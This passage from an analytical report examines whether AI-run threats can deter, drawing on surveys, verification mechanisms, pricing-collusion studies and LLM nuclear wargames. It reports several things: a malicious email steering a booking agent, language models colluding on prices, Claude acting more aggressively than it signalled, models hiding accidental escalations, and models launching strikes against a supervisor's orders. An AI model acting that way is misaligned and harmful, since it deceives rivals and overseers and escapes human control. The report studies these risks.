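Economists have studied the same idea with human agents. The owners of a firm can pay its manager according to sales instead of profit, which gives the manager a reason to fight a price war the owners would rather avoid. A competitor that knows about the contract may stay out of the market. A deterrer could likewise appoint an agent with fixed instructions to retaliate, and a target that knew the instructions would expect punishment.

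The effect weakens if the target cannot see the instructions, because the deterrer can then secretly tell its agent to back down. Michael Katz found in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that hidden contracts can still act as commitments when the principal has trouble controlling the agent. The earlier example of unreliable training is similar, because the target there had reason to examine the policy itself.

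In *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai distinguish between giving an agent instructions and giving it incentives. A fixed launch rule is an instruction. A learned policy is closer to an agent with incentives, because training rewards certain results without specifying how to achieve them. Even if the owner published the whole reward scheme, a rival would have to work out what behaviour it had produced.

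An owner may also keep the power to stop the machine. This weakens the threat, but the threat can still deter because the machine will punish an attack unless the owner intervenes. Suppose the target thinks the owner would stop the machine after 80 per cent of real attacks. The chance of punishment after an attack, p1, is then 0.2, which is enough to deter the target in the running example if it won't be punished when it holds back. The threat fails only if the target thinks the owner is at least 90 per cent likely to intervene in time.

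### What people think of an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

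In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that AI systems would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

In the first two experiments, members of the public each read one of these versions. In the first experiment, participants were told outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second left this out, because a real system might allow a human override. In the third, members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

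| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | up 12.3 points | up | no significant change |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | down | down, but not significantly | down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | up about 13 points | up | no significant change |

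In the 2023 experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the threat when it was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin controlled it. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying it in both versions, so automation was far from decisive.

The MPs are closest to the people who would make such a decision, and their answers are the hardest to explain. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 per cent with Putin in control and 39.1 per cent with a computer. Automation made them more willing to back down, but it did not make them think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which the survey tested: MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or they may have thought a computer would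 give them a better excuse to offer voters.

The earlier version also includes a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicit, with Putin still in control, raised MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 3.6 percentage points. Automating the explicit threat added only about 0.6 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz's article for a general audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), reports without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the 2023 experiment clearly found both effects. The 2024 public sample showed a significant effect only on credibility, and the MPs showed one only on willingness to back down.

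The question about mistaken launches was whether Russia might use nuclear weapons even if NATO did not cross the line, so the answers roughly estimate p0. In 2023, automation raised this estimate slightly more than it raised p1, so the gap between them did not grow. By the inequality for deterrence, the threat should not have become more effective, but respondents were less willing to defy it.

They may have reacted to the overall danger without comparing the two chances. Or they may have assumed Russia would switch the system off after the crisis, in which case backing down would also end the risk of an accident. Schelling's box with the roulette wheel deters for the same reason. A system that stayed on permanently would lose this advantage.

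All three experiments used one imagined crisis and surveyed people in one country. More importantly, respondents didn't have to judge whether the system existed and whether Russia had turned it on, because intelligence agencies in the scenario had already verified both. A real government would have to decide for itself. If the public had thought it only 50 per cent likely that the system existed and was on, a simple average would cut the 12.3-point effect to about 6. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the threat. They suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system or by staking its leader's reputation on public statements.

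### A rule that people can understand

Respondents also learned exactly what would trigger the launch. The scenario mentioned artificial intelligence but described a simple rule linking the detection of NATO missiles or aircraft to a nuclear strike. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a machine they understand, and people may respond quite differently to an opaque policy.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, gives the example of a naval blockade in which autonomous vessels attack any foreign ship that comes within a set distance. The blockade is a stable tripwire if the vessels reliably follow the rule and the other side knows it. If the vessels are unreliable but the other side thinks they are reliable, the defender is bluffing. If they are reliable but the other side doesn't know it, an approaching captain has to guess whether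 they will attack. Sacks considers the first case the most stable, and points out that opaque neural networks make it hard to achieve.

The usual argument for automation is that a computer will carry out a ruinous threat unless someone has programmed it to weigh the consequences. This is true of a fixed rule, but a learned policy can acquire restraint that no one programmed. A language model trained on human writing has learned from many arguments against nuclear war, and its developers have usually trained it to avoid causing harm, so it might refuse to launch when a general would have obeyed. A policy trained on war games might launch sooner than a general would. Using either one removes the general's hesitation, but a rival cannot tell whether the policy is more or less likely to launch than a general would be.

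Sacks gives a less dangerous example from 2017, when the Chinese Communist Party developed chatbots to spread its messages. The chatbots eventually called the party corrupt and incompetent, and officials took them offline.

Suppose a fixed rule retaliates whenever its sensors report an attack. The sensors detect 95 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases where the target holds back. A target that knows this expects retaliation with probability 0.95 if it attacks (p1) and 0.01 if it holds back (p0).

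Suppose the owner replaces the rule with an opaque policy. The target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the policy acts like the rule, a 25 per cent chance that it never retaliates and a 25 per cent chance that it strikes in any crisis. This gives a p1 of 0.725 and a p0 of 0.255, so the gap between them falls from 0.94 to 0.47. That is still enough to deter an opportunist, who needs a gap of 0.1, but not the frightened government from the earlier example, which needs 0.7.

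### Putting a checkable mechanism around the policy

An owner could keep the learned policy for difficult judgements and put a small, readable mechanism between it and the weapons. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose such a mechanism for AI agents that shop, book and pay on behalf of people who cannot inspect them. It works in three steps:

1. The parties write a contract in a formal language, listing conditions that must hold at all times.
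2. Whenever the agent wants to do something, it submits the action together with a proof that the action will keep those conditions, even allowing for what the agent cannot see.
3. A program called the Airlock checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message.

In one example, a travel agency's AI arranges a family's trip under a contract that requires hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no recorded rating. A malicious email also tricks it into trying to send the family's passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks both actions because no valid proof exists for either, so it does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

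This avoids the main obstacle to verifying a large network, because the proof covers only the proposed action. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, provided it has no other way to act and the Airlock's description of the world is accurate. The parties also have to verify the software the Airlock is running. For a weapon, that brings back the problem of trusting hardware that a rival controls.

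A launch system could use the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, although they do not apply it to weapons. The contract might forbid any launch unless sensors had recorded an attack. A policy that would otherwise strike in any crisis could then strike only after a real attack or a false alarm. This would give the target an assurance that does not depend on how the owner trained the policy.

The same contract does not guarantee retaliation. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that their method prevents forbidden actions but does not ensure that requested ones happen. After an attack, the policy might never request a launch, or might fail to find a proof in time.

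To guarantee a response, the mechanism would have to start one itself. The Airlock already has a routine that can end a contract at its deadline and refund the customer, whatever the agent does. A similar routine could begin retaliation if the policy had not acted within ten minutes of a recorded attack. The table compares these arrangements, using the same sensors and beliefs about the policy as before.

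| What controls retaliation | p1 | p0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| Opaque policy | 0.725 | 0.255 | 0.470 |
| Opaque policy that can fire only after a recorded attack | 0.713 | 0.008 | 0.705 |
| The same, with automatic retaliation if the policy does nothing | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |

Restricting when the policy can fire raises the gap from 0.47 to 0.705, just enough to deter the frightened government. Because p1 falls slightly, all of the improvement comes from the lower p0. Adding automatic retaliation restores the full strength of the fixed rule, but only because a fixed rule again determines whether retaliation happens, and the policy chooses only how to retaliate. The owner has built a smaller version of Kahn's machine and has to accept that it will also respond to false alarms.

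A blackmailer could use the mechanism too. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforceable commitments can make threats more credible, and suggest that some contracts should require extra approval.

### Proving that a rule was followed

A rival might also want evidence that a particular action followed the agreed rule, while the owner wants to keep its sensor data secret. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to each action. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations, and some versions keep the underlying data private.

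The method turns a rule into an equation that equals zero only when the rule is satisfied. Perimeter's checklist makes a convenient example. Let s be 1 if the system is switched on, c be 1 if communication is lost and d be 1 if the sensors report nuclear explosions, with each being 0 otherwise. All three conditions hold exactly when

(s − 1)² + (c − 1)² + (d − 1)² = 0.

If any condition fails, the sum is at least 1. The certificate proves that the owner has values that satisfy the equation, without necessarily revealing any data behind them.

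A certificate is no use to a rival who receives it only when the missile arrives. The weapon itself would have to reject any launch command without a valid certificate, and the rival would have to know this in advance. Gabbay's paper is a proposal, and the practical system is still under development. Gabbay also warns that a certificate cannot show that the rule was wise.

### What the mechanism cannot check

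Neither method can establish that an attack has happened. In the equation above, d is 1 when the sensors report explosions, whether or not there have been any. Ciliberto and colleagues treat the match between the records and the world as an assumption that needs separate evidence about the sensors and the people who run them.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a computer error and did not pass the warning on. If a contract had allowed a launch whenever the system reported an attack, a policy could have supplied a valid proof that it was allowed to launch. Perimeter's checklist was stricter because it required evidence of explosions and a loss of communication. RAND still lists Perimeter falsely indicating an attack as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear war.

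An owner can reduce the risk of a false alarm by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose each of three sensors detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, requiring all three to agree lowers the chance of a false alarm to one in a million, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real attack to about 73 per cent. A checkable mechanism can enforce this requirement, but it can't make the sensors fail independently. If a hacker or a shared software fault has a 1 in 200 chance of triggering all three at once, the chance of a false alarm is about 5,000 times the one-in-a-million figure.

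## Can a policy be deterred without any model of its opponent?

In the earlier sections, the target had to find out in advance what the deterrer would do, by reading its policy, testing it or trusting a mechanism around it. A policy that is still learning can also be deterred by the results of its own attacks. This can work even if the policy has no model of an opponent, as long as attacks turn out badly often enough that it learns to attack less.

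The simplest such learner keeps one number for each action, its estimate of what the action is worth. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took 15 per cent of the way towards the payoff it received. Suppose it has only met rivals that never retaliate, so its estimate is 10 for attacking and 0 for holding back. If its next attack brings retaliation and a payoff of −90, the estimate for attacking falls to 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−90) = −5. Holding back now has the higher estimate, so the learner stops attacking.

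Neither number describes the deterrer, so the learner is easy to mislead. While it holds back, its estimate for attacking stays at −5 even if the deterrer has given up retaliation. It can discover the change only by attacking occasionally as an experiment, and it would take three unpunished attacks to bring the estimate back above zero. A single punished attack could also deter the learner from attacking a rival that retaliates only 5 per cent of the time, even though attacking that rival is worth 5 on average.

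### Price wars between algorithms

The first clear case of learned deterrence comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products and repeatedly set prices. Either firm can gain in the short run by undercutting the other, but if both do, they end up at a low competitive price. In this report's terms, a price cut is the attack and a price war is the punishment.

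Each firm used Q-learning to set its price. This method is like the simple learner above, but it keeps separate estimates for each situation and counts later profits as well as immediate ones. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations, and each algorithm kept 3,375 estimates. It used the rival's last price like any other fact about the market. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

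The algorithms learned to keep prices high. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This does not by itself show deterrence, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and both then returned gradually to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

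The return to high prices is the assurance, since it makes cooperation worthwhile again. Permanent price wars, a standard threat in economic theory, never appeared. Algorithms that experiment would soon have triggered one by accident and been stuck in it.

When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, or gave no weight to future profits, they priced almost competitively. So this kind of deterrence needs no model of the opponent, but it does need memory of recent behavior and some weight on future rewards. It also needs long training. With typical settings, the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to settle into stable behavior.

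### What later studies found

In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rewrote the simulation in another programming language and found the same range of profits and the same price wars. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) confirmed the punishment with a stricter test, comparing two copies of a market that differed only in one forced price cut. The Q-learning algorithms responded by cutting their prices by 1.3 times the forced cut.

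But in a simulated financial market, Tran and Yu found Q-learning algorithms that traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, even though cheating was profitable and neither algorithm punished the other. They had stopped making aggressive trades after random noise made those trades look bad. The simple learner that stops attacking after one unlucky attempt makes the same error, and an observer could easily mistake the resulting restraint for deterrence.

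Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, without extra training. Pairs of models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level in runs of 300 rounds, and a later version of the paper found the same with GPT-5.2. The researchers also reset some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with advice to avoid price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so the prospect of retaliation seems to have been part of the cause.

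Whether the rival would have retaliated is less clear. Of the nine prompted agents that Tran and Yu tested on pricing, only one, which used GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. A model may therefore avoid cutting its price to prevent a price war that its rival would not start.

High prices also depend on how similar the rivals are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two patient language models priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one of them pursued only immediate profit, the markup fell to 10 per cent. When a patient model was paired with a Q-learning algorithm, the markup was 8 per cent if the algorithm was still learning and 2 per cent if it was frozen. The study measured prices rather than responses to cheating, so its results cannot show how much of the difference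 in markups came from weaker deterrence. Still, the policies of rival militaries would probably differ at least as much as these.

### What a steady deterrer can secure

A theorem about regret covers many learning methods at once. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the single action that was best overall, against the same moves by its opponent. A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

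In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that, under mild conditions, a player who sticks to a well-chosen strategy can get nearly the Stackelberg value on average against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the payoff the player would get if the learner saw the commitment and made its best reply. In the deterrence game, it is 0 for the deterrer, because a target that saw that retaliation was certain would hold back.

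The proof is simple in this case. If the deterrer retaliates after every attack, each attack leaves the target 90 worse off than holding back would have, so its regret is 90 times the number of attacks. Any limit on its regret therefore also limits how often it attacks. Suppose its regret is at most 100 times the square root of the number of rounds:

| Rounds | Most regret | Most attacks | Share of rounds |
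|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 11 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 111 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,111 | 0.11% |

Over 10,000 rounds, the deterrer would lose at most about 0.22 per round on average, compared with 5 if it let the target attack every time. But because the guarantee limits only the average loss, the total number of attacks can keep rising even as they become rarer.

The target takes longer to learn from a weaker threat. If the deterrer retaliates after only 15 per cent of attacks, each attack leaves the target 5 worse off on average, and the same limit on regret allows 2,000 attacks in 10,000 rounds. Punishing the target when it holds back as well would slow learning further. The gap between p1 and p0 still has to exceed 0.1, but for this kind of learner these are the actual rates of punishment rather than the target's beliefs about them.

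Slow learning can reduce the committed player's payoff. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that in some games, the committed player's shortfall can be far larger than the learner's regret. The deterrence game is easier, because retaliating every time is the clearest way to teach the target and does the committed player no harm while the target holds back. Facing several learners at once is also harder. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the committed player gets less than its Stackelberg value.

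Learning can also work against the deterrer. Suppose the target always attacks and the deterrer's policy learns only from the payoff of each round. Retaliating gives it −20 and doing nothing gives it −5, so it learns to stop retaliating. A policy meant to deter must either be fixed or learn from the later effects of its retaliation. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that undercut its prices. The model learned to match the cuts when training gave it credit for later profits, but not when training counted only immediate profit.

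### Learning from other people's punishment

A target can learn faster if it sees what happened to earlier attackers. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) analyses a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but knows everything that happened before. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to. If that player is patient enough, it can get nearly its full commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium. If the opponents see no such chance, a wide range of worse outcomes is also possible (Manea, *Reputation*).

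In the deterrence game, even a tiny chance that the deterrer always retaliates is enough to stop attacks eventually. A target attacks only if it puts the chance of retaliation below 10 per cent. Suppose the first target thinks there is a one in a million chance that the deterrer is a type that always retaliates. It attacks, and the deterrer retaliates. The target had thought retaliation less than 10 per cent likely, but it was certain if the deterrer was the type that always retaliates, so the next target should consider that type more than ten times as likely as before. After five retaliations, the probability of that type exceeds 10 per cent and nobody attacks again. The deterrer has lost 100 in total.

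Five attacks are far fewer than the regret limit allows, but these targets learn with a model of their opponent. They had to give some probability to a committed deterrer before they saw one. A target that started with a probability of exactly zero could never update, since ten times zero is zero. If a policy is replaced every month, its owner could benefit from this kind of learning by training each new version on the record of past crises.

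Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result has to change when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same. A target that holds back can't tell a deterrer that would retaliate from one that wouldn't, which does the deterrer no harm. The more dangerous case is a target that always attacks, because it can't tell a deterrer that punishes only attacks from one that strikes regardless. A frightened target could go on attacking and never discover that restraint was safe.

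### Players who never learn to predict each other

Experience does not always make rivals predictable. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that in some repeated games at least one perfectly rational player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rule it uses.

Their main example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player A wins if the choices match and player B wins if they differ. Neither knows exactly how much the other values the prizes. For players who care only about the current round, the argument runs as follows:

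1. Suppose both players predict well, and A is sure to play heads. B foresees this and plays tails. But A should have foreseen that and played tails too, so the predictions cannot both be right.
2. Good predictions are therefore possible only if the players randomise.
3. A rational player randomises only if both choices look exactly equally good. When the values of the prizes come from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero.
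4. So at least one player's predictions must be wrong.

Foster and Young extend the result to players who care about the future, which takes a much longer proof. They contrast it with earlier work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who showed that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means each player's beliefs give some probability to the strategy the opponent is really using. The condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies.

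The theorem does not cover the basic deterrence game. It applies to small variations on games where one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise. In the deterrence game, both sides want to avoid a punished attack, and in some equilibria neither player randomises. A deterrer that retaliates after every attack is also trying to be predictable.

Deterrence by denial can be closer to matching pennies. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two sites, and an attacker wants to strike the other. Each gains by outguessing the other, so they may never learn to predict each other. The attacker could still learn from its average result alone that its attacks fail too often to be worthwhile.

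### Lessons that come too late

Deng and colleagues' theorem covers both learners that see what every action would have earned and learners that see only the results of their own actions. A target in the deterrence game is normally the second kind, because it can find out whether an attack would bring retaliation only by attacking.

The target also has to keep attacking occasionally. If it never attacked again and the deterrer later stopped retaliating, the target would miss a gain of 10 every round, and its regret would grow without limit. A learner of this kind that guarantees low regret against every possible opponent can therefore never be completely deterred.

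Occasional attacks might be tolerable in computer networks, where minor intrusions happen constantly, but not in nuclear crises. If serious crises came twice a year, 850,000 rounds would take 425,000 years, and even the regret limit in the table would allow 11 attacks in the first 50 years.

The first attack may also end the game. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) shows that when players' actions affect the chance that play stops for good, a patient player may get no benefit from reputation, even if everyone can see all its actions. In the example with a one in a million doubt, a deterrer might have to retaliate five times to convince later targets. If it had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each attack, it would survive all five about 3 per cent of the time. If retaliation destroyed the target instead, only other states could learn from it.

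Luo shows that reputation can still work under two conditions. The future has to be valuable enough to the long-lived player to make keeping its commitment worthwhile, and opponents who hold the same beliefs about that player have to act the same way. The second condition rules out complicated equilibria in which the player is rewarded later for breaking its commitment, even though doing so will probably end the game.

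Many policies also stop learning before they face a real rival, because the owner wants to deploy the same version it tested. Retaliating against such a policy does not change how it will act next time, though it may persuade the owner to replace it. Language models are a partial exception, because their behaviour can change in response to the history in their instructions even while their weights stay fixed, as happened in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

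### Training against an imagined rival

An owner can avoid these losses by letting the policy attack simulated rivals before deployment. What the policy learns then depends on how those rivals behave. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model against three kinds of rival in the pricing game, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price.

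| Rival during training | What the model learned | Response to a copy's price cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | to charge a fixed markup, near the competitive price | none |
| One that copied its last price | to keep its price near the monopoly level | none |
| One that undercut it | to match price cuts | matched the cut |

The last row describes the successful runs. In only four of nine did the model's response make undercutting unprofitable.

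The model in the second row had learned to be deterred. Its training rival answered every price cut with one of its own, so the model kept its price high. It kept its price high even when paired with a copy that never punished, although a cut would have earned it more. In the terms of the first section, training against a threat had produced a policy that never attacks, rather than one that attacks unless threatened. That benefits the rival, but the model's owner might not want it.

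The opposite mistake, underestimating how often a rival will retaliate, leads to war. Suppose the owner builds the simulation on the expectation that the rival will retaliate after only 5 per cent of attacks. An attack in the simulation is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so training favours attacking. If the real rival retaliates 90 per cent of the time, an attack is actually worth 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −80. Other governments may believe the rival's threat, but it does not restrain a frozen policy that was trained on the wrong retaliation rate.

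An owner that is unsure about the rival can train the policy against a varied set of opponents. This gives the policy more reason to act on information about the opponent it faces. Tran and Yu's model had no such reason because it trained against copies of itself, which never cheated systematically.

But an owner cannot easily cover every useful response this way. None of Tran and Yu's language models learned on its own to wage the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, even though it would have been profitable. The models almost never tried one, so training had little to reinforce. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

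Even realistic practice may not transfer to a new opponent. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms that had learned with different partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but only because the algorithms were still learning, so a frozen policy could not recover this way.

The owner could try to learn about the rival first. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Deterrence* reports a simulation in which a learning agent worked out an adversary's preferences, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, over repeated rounds of a deterrence game. Real rivals interact far fewer times and may have reasons to mislead. A rival that wants its threat to affect a policy that will be frozen before the next crisis has to convince the people building the simulation before training ends.

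## How have AI models responded to threats in simulated crises?

A language model can take part in a simulated crisis without special training, because its training data already include a lot of writing about war and diplomacy. Researchers can put the model in charge of a country, have a rival threaten it and record what it does. These simulations can show whether threats change the model's behaviour and whether a rival could have predicted that behaviour.

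### A nuclear crisis between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed of these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear war against cities. Payne gave each option a score but showed the models only verbal descriptions. A formal protest scored 3, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion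 to the gap, and a side that gained enough won outright.

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back off. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at or above the level of nuclear signalling. It did so after 18 per cent of those scoring 450 or more, although an appendix counts only 4 cases in 28, or 14 per cent. Of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 77 preceded a de-escalation. No model made a concession. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions.

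These figures mostly measure compellence, because a threat counts as successful only if the rival pulled back. Deterrence also succeeds when a rival that would have escalated stays where it is. The figures don't include a baseline for how often rivals would have de-escalated without a nuclear threat. If that rate is 10 per cent, the threats helped, but if it is 40 per cent, they made things worse.

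The rules also discouraged backing down, since a side that de-escalated lost territory to a rival that did not. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules had no penalty for ruined cities. In terms of the running example, the target lost by holding back and faced much less than the loss of 100 it should have feared. People playing a board game with these rules might also have refused to make concessions.

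### A reputation for restraint

The rules cannot explain everything, because the three models played the same game very differently. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" in 51 per cent of their assessments, more often than for either of the other models. But they believed it would not hit back, so they escalated. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, despite having the stronger nuclear force.

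GPT-5.2 resembled the timid deterrer in the earlier table. It was unlikely to punish restraint (low p0), but also unlikely to punish an attack (low p1). This was bad for GPT-5.2 but mildly encouraging for deterrence, because its opponents seem to have adjusted to what they expected it to do, and threats rely on such adjustment.

High credibility did not guarantee peace either. When Claude played itself, each copy generally believed the other's threats, but they crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne concludes that credibility can encourage aggression. One game per pairing is too few to establish this, but it fits the earlier example of a deterrer so reckless that its target does better to attack.

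### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20. The models were told the limit, and in these games the results nearly reversed.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
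| Games in which GPT-5.2 reached 450 or more | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a change this large in GPT-5.2's wins would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. A change as large as the one seen in its use of the most extreme options would happen only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the evidence for that change is much stronger.

In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude interpreted as a sign that its rival's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities, and won. In a longer game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise conventional forces on turn 19, because it had so often done less than it signalled. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes.

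A rival that knew GPT-5.2 only from its open-ended games would have expected it to reach 450 in about one game in six. Seeing more open-ended games would have made the rival more confident in that estimate without showing how the model behaves under a deadline. A rival with a copy of the model could have tested it with a deadline, but one with only the historical record would have had to guess that deadlines mattered.

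Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would destroy their country and all options must be considered. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stakes.

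### Could the models predict one another?

Payne's forecasts are a direct test of whether one opaque policy can anticipate another.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Actions within 50 points of the model's own signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

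The 50-point margin makes the forecasts look better than they were. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so a forecast of a formal protest counted as "within 50 points" even if the rival sent troops across the border.

Serious underestimates were uncommon, but a crisis involves many forecasts. If Claude, the best forecaster, had an independent 6 per cent chance of a serious underestimate on each turn, it would have a 71 per cent chance of making at least one over 20 turns.

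Claude's signals were less reliable when the stakes were higher. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but the match rate fell to 27 per cent for actions scoring between 200 and 500. In that range, 70 per cent of actions were more aggressive than the signal. Opponents could see a record of Claude's recent signals and actions, but according to Payne they failed to adapt.

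Payne's appendices are also inconsistent about whether a rival saw a signal before choosing its own action or only on the next turn. If it was only on the next turn, the signal could not have deterred the rival's action in the turn it was sent.

The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. The program informed only the model whose action it had replaced. This happened on 46 turns, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Not disclosing an accident raises p0, because the other side concludes that restraint will not protect it.

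*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis. They caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, each time after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose the third war deliberately. The critique also notes that Payne's totals combine accidental and chosen escalations, which makes the models look more aggressive than they were.

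### Where the escalation comes from

Models had also tended to escalate in earlier simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had copies of a model run eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the comparison showed that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shift when the scenario changes.

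Later models did not clearly do better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which models took catastrophic actions without instruction and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The owner of such a policy could not give believable assurances about how it would act.

Nobody has a good explanation for why the models escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers behind the 2024 simulation, told Politico, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between AI players and answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We don't know."

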